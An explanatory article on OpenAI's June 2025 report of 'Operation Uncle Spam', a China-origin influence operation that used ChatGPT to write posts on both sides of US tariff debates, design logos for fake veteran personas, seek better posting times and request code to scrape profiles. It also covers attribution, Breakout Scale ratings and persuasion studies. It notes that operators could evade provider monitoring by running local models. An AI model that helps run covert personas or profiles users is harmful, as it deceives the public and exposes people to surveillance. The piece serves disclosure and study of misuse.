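# Operation Uncle Spam: a China-origin campaign that posted on both sides of US politics

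## What OpenAI reported and whom it held responsible

Operation Uncle Spam is OpenAI's name for a set of ChatGPT accounts used to write social media posts on both sides of US political disputes, especially over tariffs. The posts appeared on X and Bluesky under the names of invented Americans. OpenAI banned the accounts and described them in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), a report on ten cases of misuse. It traced the operation to China after a lead from Meta, but did not say who in China was responsible.

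OpenAI chose the name, a pun on Uncle Sam, for the volume of the content and its American focus. The case takes up about three of the report's 46 pages. OpenAI judged that four of the report's ten cases likely began in China. Its announcement page for the report is dated June 5, but an NPR story on Michigan Public's site, *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), gives the publication date as Wednesday, which was June 4. OpenAI did not say when the accounts were active or when it banned them, and said only that there were "a number of" them.

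An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. It usually posts through personas, which are invented people or groups. Meta forbids such operations under the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which its *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) defines as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at its centre. Meta's investigators look at behavior rather than content. That is the only workable approach for a case like Uncle Spam, because a post for or against tariffs expresses an opinion that many real Americans hold. Such a post can deceive readers about who is behind it without saying anything false.

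### What an AI company sees and what a platform sees

OpenAI can read what an account asked ChatGPT for and what ChatGPT produced, including drafts that were never posted and sometimes office paperwork. The operators of Sneer Review, another campaign in the June 2025 report, had ChatGPT write a performance review of their own work. Investigators can also search the web for generated text to find the accounts that posted it. OpenAI has a much harder time judging the audience. Some of the Uncle Spam accounts had thousands of followers, but OpenAI could not tell whether the followers were real.

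Meta can see the accounts on its own services, including when they post, who follows them and who reacts. It can also look for connections to networks it has removed before, but it cannot see what people type into ChatGPT.

The companies share leads with each other. In late 2024, OpenAI gave Meta information about a small part of a campaign in Ghana, which had used AI to write comments praising a fictitious youth movement. Meta then found a larger network, removed 42 Facebook accounts, one Page and 33 Instagram accounts, and found links to DigitSol, a marketing firm from the United Arab Emirates with an office in Ghana.

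Meta gave OpenAI a lead on Uncle Spam, but no company was publicly named as responsible for the operation. It is also unclear what the lead contained. OpenAI named X and Bluesky as the platforms involved, and Meta owns neither. Meta may have found related accounts on Facebook or Instagram, but neither company has published anything that would confirm this or rule it out.

### How OpenAI got to "China-origin"

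OpenAI published its judgement of who ran the operation but almost none of the evidence for it. As far as outsiders can tell, Meta supplied a lead, and OpenAI then found the ChatGPT accounts, banned them and linked them to a "China-origin influence operation". That label places the operators in China without saying that the Chinese government directed them. In a passage about the accounts' interest in good posting times, OpenAI also mentioned Meta's "original 2022 report on this threat actor". "Threat actor" is the security term for whoever is behind hostile activity, so OpenAI took the ChatGPT users to be the same people, or at least the same group, whose fake accounts Meta had removed in 2022.

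The identification depends entirely on that phrase. OpenAI gave no argument for it and published a few screenshots, but no list of accounts that an outside researcher could compare with the older network.

OpenAI gave more detail about other Chinese cases in the same report. The Sneer Review accounts mostly wrote their prompts in Chinese. One user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, though OpenAI said it could not verify this. The network's performance review closely matched what it did online. In another operation, VAGue Focus, the accounts wrote prompts in Chinese and were active mostly during business hours in mainland China. OpenAI did not say what language the Uncle Spam prompts were in.

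OpenAI headed the Uncle Spam chapter "China-origin" and the Sneer Review and VAGue Focus chapters "Likely China-origin", even though Uncle Spam is the thinnest of these cases. Its executive summary put "likely" in front of all four Chinese cases. One plausible guess is that the extra confidence in the chapter heading came from Meta, which also supplied the lead.

A year later, OpenAI made a more specific attribution than it had for Uncle Spam. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts whose users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from China. They also asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports. From this evidence, OpenAI concluded that the users probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company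 whose clients included provincial governments. A second cluster in the report used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI said it could not identify the institution. The report gives its evidence in both cases, so readers can judge how much weight it deserves. OpenAI may have had similar evidence about Uncle Spam and withheld it, as companies have reason to do because operators can read threat reports too, or it may have had none.

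### The network Meta removed in 2022

The 2022 report is much fuller. According to Nimmo and Torrey (2022), in *Taking down coordinated inauthentic behavior from Russia and China*, the Chinese network had 81 Facebook accounts, eight Pages, one Group and two Instagram accounts, with a presence on Twitter and on two Czech petition sites. Its activity ran from the autumn of 2021 to September 2022 in four largely separate efforts, each with its own audience and around half a dozen accounts. (Four times half a dozen is well short of 81. Nimmo and Torrey did not explain the difference.)

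The first cluster of accounts started in late November 2021 and posted mostly in Chinese. They accused the United States of surveillance and cyberattacks against China, in long posts and later in memes. The operators were careless with the personas, giving the accounts English women's names but profile pictures of men in formal dress.

A second batch of accounts appeared at the end of March 2022, most of them posing as American conservatives. They called for gun rights and limits on abortion, and accused politicians of corruption, including Joe Biden, Nancy Pelosi and the Republican Mitt Romney. Most posted about a dozen times each and stopped by mid-April. One account in this group wrote in French and shared a link to supposedly leaked documents about American bioweapons work in Ukraine, which the Russian defence ministry had published ten days earlier. The only outsider who replied called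 it a fake.

The third cluster switched to posing as liberals. From the end of April until early August, a handful of accounts and Pages that claimed to be in Florida, Texas and California attacked Republicans over abortion and guns, and often targeted Senator Marco Rubio. One of the conservative accounts, which had been posting against Biden, "flipped", in Nimmo and Torrey's word, to supporting abortion rights under the same identity. Its earlier posts were still visible.

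Accounts in the fourth cluster, from late July, posed as Czechs, attacked the Czech government for supporting Ukraine and warned against antagonizing China. Their petitions got a few hundred signatures, the only measurable response to any of the four clusters.

The campaign's efforts aimed at Americans attracted almost no audience. A meme about Biden and another about Rubio each drew a single engagement, and no US-facing Page had more than a handful of followers. The accounts posted rarely, during Chinese office hours, and made mistakes in English, such as "I can't live in an America on regression !" Some of the few people who responded said the accounts were fake.

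Meta publicized the network more for its target than its size. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) called it the first Chinese network Meta had disrupted that focused on US domestic politics ahead of the midterm elections. Earlier Chinese operations had mostly criticized America to the rest of the world. Nimmo summed up their message at the press briefing as "America bad, China good" (Inquirer, *Meta says it removed China-based propaganda operation targeting US midterms*). Twitter took down the network's accounts on its service.

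### How far the 2022 link goes

Even if OpenAI was right that the ChatGPT users of 2025 were the operators of 2022, that would not identify a sponsor. Another Meta executive at the 2022 briefing said the company lacked the evidence to say who in China was behind the network, Inquirer reported. OpenAI tied its accounts to an actor Meta had never identified, and did not name an institution, company or ministry itself.

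Whether OpenAI was right is harder to judge. The best reason to believe it is that the lead came from Meta, which had investigated the earlier network and had access to account records that outsiders lack. Meta could therefore have found a technical link between the two networks, if one existed.

In both the 2022 network and Uncle Spam, someone in China posed as Americans with opposed views, but this similarity alone can't establish a match because other operations also take opposing sides. Sneer Review published comments both praising and condemning the closure of the US foreign aid agency. Meta described a separate China-origin network aimed at Tibetan exiles, in which one fake account supported the Dalai Lama while another criticized him. The 2022 network and Uncle Spam also differed in method. The 2022 network posed as conservatives in early spring and as liberals from the end of April,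 whereas the Uncle Spam accounts often produced opposed content within the same working session. This difference doesn't rule out a match, since operators can change their habits in three years.

Ben Nimmo, Meta's global threat intelligence lead in 2022, co-wrote its report that year with Mike Torrey, a security engineer. By June 2025 Nimmo was principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team and the first of five people named as authors on the OpenAI report. Having worked on the first network, he was well placed to recognize it again. But the two reports are not independent, because Nimmo worked on both and Meta supplied the lead for the second. OpenAI does not mention any outside researcher checking the connection.

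OpenAI later put the case study on its website as a separate page, *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025), without the sentence about Meta's 2022 findings that had ended the passage on posting times. The page still mentions Meta's lead, and the words "China-origin influence operation" still carry a link, but readers can't tell from the visible text that OpenAI had identified these accounts with a known network. The page also credits OpenAI instead of the five individual authors. It is dated June 1, 2025, a few days before the report it was taken from, so the date doesn't show when OpenAI made the changes.

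The web version omits the attribution's only stated link to earlier research. OpenAI more likely cut it to shorten the text than to retract it quietly, because the web version also omits half a sentence explaining the scale on which OpenAI rated the operation's impact. OpenAI gave no reason for either cut.

### What Meta and China said

Meta came closest to supporting the connection, a month before OpenAI published. Its *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (May 2025) announced the removal of another network from China, made up of 157 Facebook accounts, 19 Pages, one Group and 17 Instagram accounts. Meta linked it to two older Chinese operations, one of them the September 2022 network. If Meta was right, something connected with the 2022 network was still running in early 2025, which fits OpenAI's account. But the network Meta removed in 2025 targeted Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan. Meta mentioned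 no posts aimed at Americans and no activity on X or Bluesky, and like OpenAI it did not say what the links were.

The other older operation, which Meta had reported in February 2024, appears to be the one in Engadget's *Meta takes down Chinese Facebook accounts posing as US military families*. Its 33 Facebook accounts and handful of Pages and groups criticized US policy on Taiwan, Israel and Ukraine. It may be linked to Uncle Spam, which invented American veterans. But neither OpenAI nor Meta has publicly connected the two, and posing as a soldier's family is an obvious choice for anyone who wants to sound both patriotic and disaffected.

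Meta published nothing else in 2025 on the activity that OpenAI described. The Chinese case in Meta's February report was the Tibetan one, and the summary of influence operations in its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) lists none from China. Meta reported on Chinese networks again in March 2026, as it noted in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), so the lack of reporting on this activity is certain only for 2025. This leaves OpenAI as the only public source for the claim that the 2022 operators had returned to argue about tariffs.

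No reply from Chinese officials to the June 2025 report has come to light, and NPR's story on the report did not include one. The Chinese embassy rejected OpenAI's June 2026 report as groundless, according to Washinmura's *OpenAI* (2026), but that response concerned the later campaigns about data centers and technology policy.

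## How the accounts used ChatGPT

Uncle Spam's operators asked ChatGPT for social media posts, advice on when to publish them, logos for invented people and groups, and help collecting data about real users. OpenAI published some of the output but none of the prompts, so outsiders know about these requests only from the company's summary.

### Posts for and against tariffs

Most of the work was writing. The accounts asked for comments that supported tariffs and comments that opposed them, often in the same "operational session". OpenAI did not define that term, but it presumably means one stretch of work on an account. OpenAI printed two of the tariff tweets, one for each side, and a further set of tweets from fictitious personas. It said the content ranged across US politics, but tariffs are the only policy issue it named. (The same report also shows tweets connecting tariffs with foreign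 aid. Those came from Sneer Review.)

The detail about sessions is the best evidence that the contradiction was deliberate. If separate ChatGPT users had generated the two kinds of tweet, they might simply have disagreed with each other. A single user could want both sides for an innocent reason, such as preparing for a debate, but wouldn't usually then post the results as several different Americans.

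OpenAI did not say how many posts it found, how they split between the two sides, or whether any persona argued both, as one account did in 2022. It called the texts "comments", which could mean standalone posts or replies to other people's posts. An account with no real followers may reach nobody with a standalone post, but its replies can reach the other person's audience. OpenAI gave more detail about other operations. An Iran-linked group usually asked for about a dozen tweets at a time, and a Philippine operation asked for comments of up to ten words, on themes that ChatGPT had suggested after analyzing other people's posts.

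ChatGPT had little reason to refuse, since a request for a tweet about tariffs looks the same whoever makes it. Ben Nimmo called such requests a gray area in a June 2026 talk on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI trains its models to refuse the most dangerous requests, but someone who asks for a tweet or a picture may be harmless, so the company relies on investigators to look for harmful users.

*Tariff Tirade*, a report by the network analysis company Graphika, describes a different network of at least 1,070 X accounts that criticized US tariffs in April 2025. Graphika thought the operators were very likely aligned with China's interests but could not tie them to a known operation. The accounts copied posts from real users and often used them as replies to unrelated posts. One answered a post about a Japanese tulip fair with a passage on the US Constitution, and others replied to a Bitcoin post with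 a comment about drug manufacturing in China. Some listed their location as "CaliforniaCaliforniaCalifornia". ChatGPT would have helped those operators avoid the mismatched replies, because it can write something relevant to each post, but it would not have fixed the locations.

### When to post

The accounts also asked ChatGPT which posting times would get the most engagement. OpenAI suggested that this "may be a sign of adversarial adaptation", meaning that the operators had changed their habits to overcome an earlier weakness, the schedule Meta described in 2022.

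Nimmo and Torrey found that the 2022 accounts mostly posted from nine to five, Monday to Friday, in China. They took a long lunch break and did much less at weekends. China was 12 hours ahead of Florida, so a nine-to-five day there ran from 9pm to 5am on the American east coast. The two memes that Nimmo and Torrey used as examples, from April 18 and August 2, 2022, both went up at about 4am Eastern. That is 4pm in China, an hour before the end of the shift. (They wrote "Eastern Standard Time", but Florida was on daylight time on both dates. Taken literally, the time would be 5pm in China, which still fits.)

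The mismatch was smaller farther west. Some of the 2022 personas claimed to live in Texas and California, and the same shift looks different from there in summer:

| China | Florida | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9am | 9pm the day before | 8pm the day before | 6pm the day before |
| Noon | Midnight | 11pm the day before | 9pm the day before |
| 4pm | 4am | 3am | 1am |
| 5pm | 5am | 4am | 2am |

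An operator in China could therefore reach Californians after dinner by posting first thing in the morning. Afternoon posts were less well timed because they went out during the American night. The American weekend was also hard to cover. Friday's shift in China ended before dawn on Friday in the United States, so the operators had mostly stopped by the time Americans finished their working week.

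The request for better posting hours doesn't show that the operators wanted to hide a Chinese workday. Someone whose schedule had been published, with a chart, would have good reason to ask, but anyone who runs a social media account might ask the same thing. OpenAI said the aim was to maximize engagement.

Asking for advice doesn't show that the operators followed it. OpenAI did not report what ChatGPT recommended or when the posts appeared. The posting times would largely answer the question. A cluster between 9pm and 5am Eastern would mean little had changed, while a steady flow through the American day would point to night shifts or scheduling software. Outsiders can't check this without a list of the accounts. The times when the operators used ChatGPT would be less useful, because a person can write a post at 10am in Beijing and schedule it for any time.

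The argument also depends on OpenAI being right to link this campaign to the 2022 network, since different operators would have had no old schedule to correct. The request is good evidence that the operators wanted more readers, but only weak evidence that they had learned from being caught.

### Logos and invented veterans

The operators used ChatGPT's image generator to make stylized logos as profile pictures for their personas. OpenAI showed one example, a Bluesky account with a "Veterans for Justice" logo that also posted text from the operation. OpenAI said the accounts concentrated on personas of US veterans critical of the current administration. It did not mention any veteran personas who supported the administration, so these personas look more one-sided than the tariff posts.

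A logo doesn't have to look like a real person, and using one avoids the risk that someone will recognize a stolen photograph. In 2022, according to Nimmo and Torrey, one of the network's accounts impersonated a student activist in California using the student's own photographs, which the student or a friend could have recognized. A generated face avoids that problem but can have visible flaws. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) of Graphika found easily detectable AI images among the American personas of Spamouflage, a long-running China-linked network of fake accounts. Another network, which Graphika judged very likely to be in China, also used AI to make logos for its news websites, and left part of what appears to be the image prompt in one site's source code: "vibrant and sleek logo design for a news website".

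Foreign operators were impersonating American veterans well before they had image generators. Vietnam Veterans of America (VVA), a membership organization, began investigating the practice in August 2017 after finding a Facebook page called "Vietnam Vets of America". Kristofer Goldsmith, VVA's chief investigator, told Congress in *Hijacking our Heroes* (2019) that the page used VVA's logo as its first profile picture and drew nearly 250,000 followers, about twice as many as VVA's own page. One of its most successful posts linked to a copied news story about proposed cuts to veterans' benefits. The story was true but several months old, and the page's operators had changed the date to make it look urgent.

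VVA reported each use of its logo, and the operators promptly removed them all. Facebook then decided that the name and the imitation did not break its rules. The page came down only after press coverage and questions from members of Congress. VVA later traced related accounts to someone in Plovdiv, Bulgaria. If the operators had used an original AI-made logo for an invented organization, VVA could not have gotten even the logo removed, because no real organization would have owned it.

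Goldsmith's *VVA Investigative Report* (2019) found that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran online influence operations, had aimed at least 113 advertisements at veterans and followers of veterans' organizations. It also found Russian propaganda and similar divisive material on pages with administrators in at least 30 countries. Foreigners controlled a "Vets for Trump" page with more than 131,000 followers. Another page, with more than 100,000 followers and confirmed or suspected foreign administrators, praised Obama and attacked Trump. Some operators wanted to make money from counterfeit merchandise or romance scams.

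Goldsmith called veterans an "economically efficient target". He argued that they are more likely than any other group to vote and to get others to vote, and that Americans of all political views respect their opinions. *Hijacking our Heroes*, a later report by the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs that shares the hearing's title, adds that people are less likely to question a false claim once veterans have endorsed it. *Why the Kremlin Targets Veterans*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to veterans' shared identity combined with real grievances about how the government has treated them, which a foreign operator can echo.

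These explanations cover two somewhat different tactics. Goldsmith and CSIS were mostly concerned with foreigners trying to deceive veterans, but a fake veteran can also be used to impress other people. OpenAI did not say which audience "Veterans for Justice" was meant for. A veteran persona may plausibly get a better hearing than an anonymous account, but the evidence is mainly follower counts and informed opinion. The large followings also belonged to Facebook pages that had worked to build a community, sometimes over years, which a new logo on Bluesky does not provide.

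### Requests for data about real people

In the fourth kind of request, the accounts "consistently" asked for code and methods to extract personal data from X and Bluesky, including profiles and follower lists, OpenAI reported. It named three tools. Tweepy is a free software library that lets a program exchange data with X through its official interface. Nitter was an open-source website for reading X without logging in, according to *Nitter* by NLnet, its funder. Volunteers ran copies of it, with 114 open to the public at its peak, until X sent a legal demand and the original project closed in August 2026, according to Privacy Guides' *X.com Sends Privacy Frontend Nitter a Cease and Desist* (2026). Bluesky's public interface lets programs retrieve information that users have made visible on the service.

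All three have many innocent uses. Researchers collect follower lists to find fake accounts, for example. The requests are more worrying because the operators also wanted help analyzing profiles for people's personal characteristics and the organizations they belonged to. OpenAI thought the aim was "potentially" to categorize individuals or work out their associations.

This data could have served the propaganda. An operator could have used a list of people who follow veterans' groups to decide where to send a veteran persona, and real profiles to learn how such people write. The data could also have served surveillance. In February 2025, OpenAI reported on Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to write marketing material for a social media monitoring tool. The tool's creators claimed that it had sent reports of protests to China's security services, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese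 influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). OpenAI has not connected those accounts to Uncle Spam.

There is no public evidence that the operators collected anything. OpenAI didn't say whether ChatGPT supplied working code, whether anyone ran it, or whose profiles the operators wanted to study. In the introduction to the web version of its report, OpenAI wrote that the accounts used AI to "research people, movements, and online communities", but the case study below it describes only requests for code and guidance, and names no movement or community.

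Uncle Spam's operators asked ChatGPT for help with both profiling users and writing posts, but nobody has shown that they used the data from one to do the other. If they did, the campaign would have been more ambitious than its tweets suggest. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system in which AI collects data, profiles users and writes messages tailored to them. But as of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a sophisticated large-scale campaign of that kind.

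### What ChatGPT changed, and what it gave away

The 2022 operators had already posed as Americans on both sides and made memes without ChatGPT. If the same people were behind Uncle Spam, ChatGPT mainly saved them effort. In 2022, they went from conservative to liberal personas over several weeks, but with ChatGPT they could switch sides with one more request. Their English probably improved too, because a chatbot is unlikely to make the mistakes found in the 2022 posts, though OpenAI did not comment on this. It is impossible to say how much more they wrote, because OpenAI gave no figure to compare with the dozen or so posts per account in one of the 2022 clusters.

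This would fit the wider pattern in *Cheap Tricks*, where Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that AI had made influence operations faster and larger while the quality of their content stayed low. Their case studies include Sneer Review but not Uncle Spam.

Using ChatGPT also exposed the operation to OpenAI. On X, one account supported tariffs and another opposed them, with no obvious connection between the two. OpenAI could see requests for both in the same session, along with the logos, the questions about timing and the interest in other people's followers. In its June 2025 report, OpenAI made the same point about a fraudulent job-application scheme that resembled those connected to North Korea. It said that using AI at every step had probably made the schemers more efficient but had also "increased their exposure". OpenAI told Axios that it could not have connected another campaign's tweets to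 a set of web articles without seeing how the operators used AI.

Prompts can also reveal instructions that the finished posts would not contain, such as what to leave out. A later group, described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), asked for comments and images criticizing US tariffs and specified that they should feature Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping.

OpenAI began its investigation of Uncle Spam with a lead from Meta, and the operators made its work easier by mixing contradictory posts in the same ChatGPT sessions. A Russian-speaking malware developer in the June 2025 report was more careful, using each ChatGPT account for a single conversation before abandoning it, but OpenAI caught that developer too. Some China-linked hackers in the report used ChatGPT to help them set up DeepSeek, a Chinese model, on their own machines. If propagandists wrote their tweets with a model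 run that way, OpenAI would not be able to read their drafts.

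## How many people responded, and whether such posts change minds

OpenAI found little sign that people responded to Uncle Spam. Most of the operation's X posts got few or no likes or reposts. Some of the accounts had thousands of followers, but those followers rarely reacted to the posts. They may have been bought or dormant, though many real people also ignore political posts. The 2022 network also drew little response from Americans.

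Almost all of this information is about X. OpenAI gave no separate results for Bluesky and published no totals for accounts, posts or views, so "most" of the posts could mean a few dozen or tens of thousands.

The missing view counts matter most, because people can read a post without liking it. OpenAI gave views per tweet for two other operations in the same report. Tweets by STORM-2035, which it linked to Iran, typically got 150 to 350 views each and no likes. Tweets from Sneer Review's main account got around 10,000 views each. If Uncle Spam did only as well as STORM-2035, a thousand of its tweets would have collected 150,000 to 350,000 views and no likes. Some people would have seen them, but fewer than the number of views, since one person can see many tweets and the operators' own visits may count too.

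### How the Breakout Scale works

OpenAI put Uncle Spam in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Nimmo proposed the scale in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020) as a way to compare influence operations while investigators are still uncovering them. An operation's category depends on how many platforms its content is on and how many communities it reaches. In a 2022 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Nimmo defined a community as a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. He counted newspapers and celebrities' statements as platforms, along with social media.

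| Category | How far the content has spread | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that retweet one another but get no retweets from anyone else |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
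| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela began to pick up its content |
| 4 | Uncritical coverage in mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article on a backlash against Starbucks, with two embedded tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | Amplification by a celebrity or politician | Jeremy Corbyn, then Britain's opposition leader, unveiling leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
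| 6 | A policy response or other real-world effect, a credible risk of one, or a call for violence | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by an operation called Indian Chronicles |

Uncle Spam was in Category 2. It was too widespread for Category 1 because it used two platforms, X and Bluesky. It didn't belong in Category 3 because OpenAI saw no sign that real communities were passing its posts around. If the operators had posted the same messages only on X and been ignored in the same way, the campaign would have been in Category 1.

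To reach Category 3, Uncle Spam would have needed real people in several communities to share its posts. One tariff tweet popular with a single group of Trump supporters would not have been enough. The category would be less clear if several groups had shared its tweets on X while Bluesky users ignored it. Nimmo's essay for the Carnegie Endowment requires sharing by multiple communities "on each platform", which would keep the operation in Category 2. The summary of the Brookings paper requires only several platforms and several communities, so it could be read as allowing Category 3.

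An operation can reach the higher categories without first becoming widely popular. A single tweet could have taken Uncle Spam to Category 4 if a newspaper had quoted it as the view of an ordinary veteran. A repost by a senator would have taken it to Category 5. One example of Category 6 in Nimmo's Carnegie essay is organizing protests by two hostile groups at the same time and place, which would suit an operation with personas on both sides. OpenAI reported nothing of the kind.

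Operations do jump between categories. Secondary Infektion was almost always in Category 2, until Corbyn used its leak of US-UK trade documents weeks before a general election. Spamouflage was usually in Category 2 as well, but the Venezuelan foreign minister once retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers. Nimmo therefore recommended rating each moment of a long campaign separately. OpenAI gave Uncle Spam one rating for the whole operation, so readers can't tell what happened to the few posts that got a response.

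### How the other operations scored

The June 2025 report rated six influence operations, and four of them ended up somewhere in Category 2:

| Operation | Apparent origin | Response reported by OpenAI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | China | 25,000 likes on two TikTok videos; about 10,000 views per tweet from its main account | Low 3, if the figures were authentic |
| Helgoland Bite | Russia | 1,755 Telegram subscribers; over 27,000 followers on X | Upper 2 |
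| High Five | Philippines | Thousands of comments, most with no likes, replies or shares | 2 |
| Uncle Spam | China | Few or no likes or reposts for most X posts | 2 |
| VAGue Focus | China | No significant authentic engagement; 17,000 followers on one account | Low 2 |
| STORM-2035 | Iran | 150 to 350 views per tweet, no likes | 1 |

OpenAI found that Sneer Review had generated 220 comments for one TikTok video that displayed 199, so the operation probably wrote most of the apparent discussion itself. OpenAI said it would lower the operation's rating if the likes and views were also fake.

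OpenAI also described Category 3 more loosely than Nimmo had, requiring engagement on multiple platforms rather than in multiple communities. Twenty-five thousand genuine likes from people who already agreed with each other would meet OpenAI's requirement but not necessarily Nimmo's.

Category 2 covers a wide range. Some videos on High Five's TikTok channels had over a million views, while others had fewer than 100, and OpenAI warned against trusting the numbers because so many of the comments were fake. Uncle Spam got the same rating without comparable view counts. STORM-2035 got a 1, the lowest rating in the table, partly because it was posting only on X by 2025. When OpenAI first disrupted it in 2024, it was also producing content for Instagram and websites. So Uncle Spam's higher rating is not good evidence that more people cared about it than about STORM-2035.

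### What the rating can't capture

Nimmo devised the scale and co-wrote the report that used it to rate Uncle Spam. That isn't a problem in itself, since he presumably knows how to use it. A low rating benefits OpenAI because it implies that propagandists gained little from ChatGPT. But there is no sign that the company lowered the rating for this reason, and it gave Sneer Review a higher one.

The bigger problem is that outsiders cannot reproduce the rating of 2, because they have no list of the accounts. Nimmo designed the scale around data that other researchers could observe and verify.

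Nimmo also noted that the scale measures potential impact. An operation can't influence people who never see it, so a lack of audience indicates failure, but people who do see it may not be influenced. Measuring the actual effect would take much more data, collected afterwards.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a different criticism of the scale, that some operations don't need a large audience. It cites a case that the AI company Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a business used Anthropic's Claude models to run political personas for paying clients. Anthropic said that assessing such operations requires measuring relationship building and how well personas fit into communities. A persona that spends months befriending 20 people in a veterans' group might get very few likes and still matter to those people.

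There is no evidence that Uncle Spam's operators collected the profile data they asked about, but if they did, the data could be useful to them even if nobody read their tweets. OpenAI faced a similar difficulty with VAGue Focus, which tried to extract information from people in private. It rated only the public part of that operation and said it had too little evidence to assess the rest. OpenAI didn't add this qualification to Uncle Spam's rating, but that rating should probably also be read as covering only the operation's public activity.

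### What AI persuasion experiments measure

Even if some Americans read the tweets, research on influence operations in general doesn't settle whether the tweets would have changed their minds. Bateman, Hickok and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* that such operations can measurably affect beliefs and behavior, but that research had not yet answered policymakers' most pressing questions. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) explains that effects are hard to measure because one has to compare what people did with what they would have done without the operation. Likes and follower counts can't supply that comparison.

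Experiments have found that AI can change political opinions in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had been paid to research the issues beforehand. Compared with the control group, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and AI moved it by about 13, a difference of 4.6 points before rounding. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

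A second experiment helps explain the advantage. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to human speed and about 51 words per message, its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

The restricted AI was still very persuasive. It tied with the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points, so the result doesn't show that AI can't persuade anyone in a tweet-sized message. But unlike a tweet, the AI had about six rounds of conversation in which it could respond to what the other person had just said.

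Much of an AI's persuasive effect may not depend on conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI, a difference of 2.94 points. This implies that the fixed message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. With GPT-4.5, the conversation was 52% more persuasive. Between 36% and 42% of the shift from the GPT-4o conversations remained a month later.

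### Why the effects don't carry over to tweets

People in these experiments had agreed to take part and were shown the message. On social media, an invented veteran with no real following has to compete for attention with everything else in the feed. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Uncle Spam seems to have failed at the first step, whereas experiments like those above mostly measure the second.

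Suppose a post would move anyone who read it properly by 7 points, as the fixed messages did, but only one in a hundred people who come across it while scrolling reads it that way. The average shift among all of them would be 0.07 points. A better-written post might raise the 7 points a little, but it would not affect the 99 people who don't read it.

In a field experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot changed people's views much less than one openly persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.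 The covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force people into a political argument. A tweet is even less able to, since the covert chatbot's users had come to talk to it. But the experiment didn't test social media posts, and it can't rule out that seeing many accounts take the same position affects people in a way that one chatbot doesn't.

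Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world; political campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the technology, so its effects ought to be visible somewhere. That is a fair point, though a small effect from a covert campaign would be very hard to detect.

Uncle Spam's effects would be especially hard to find. If its tweets persuaded some people to support tariffs and an equal number to oppose them, average opinion would not change. A researcher would have to look for a widening gap between the two groups, which these experiments did not measure.

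### Whether cheaper posts are a reason to worry

Nimmo concluded in June 2025 that AI had not generally brought these operations more engagement. "Better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes," he told reporters, according to the NPR story on Michigan Public's site. He was talking about operations that OpenAI had caught, mostly in their early stages. An operation that used AI well enough to pass for a group of real Americans would be harder to catch and might never appear in a threat report. His remark is therefore good evidence about Uncle Spam and the other operations OpenAI caught, but weaker evidence about how much AI can help propagandists in general.

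Low engagement was normal before chatbots, too. Renée DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes six networks aimed at the 2022 midterms, three linked to China and three to Iran. Twitter disclosed them in October 2022 and gave their posts to outside researchers, including DiResta's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) got no likes. DiResta cautions that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". A huge number of posts can sound frightening even when hardly anyone has read them. The same caution applies to the name Uncle Spam, which suggests a large volume of posts.

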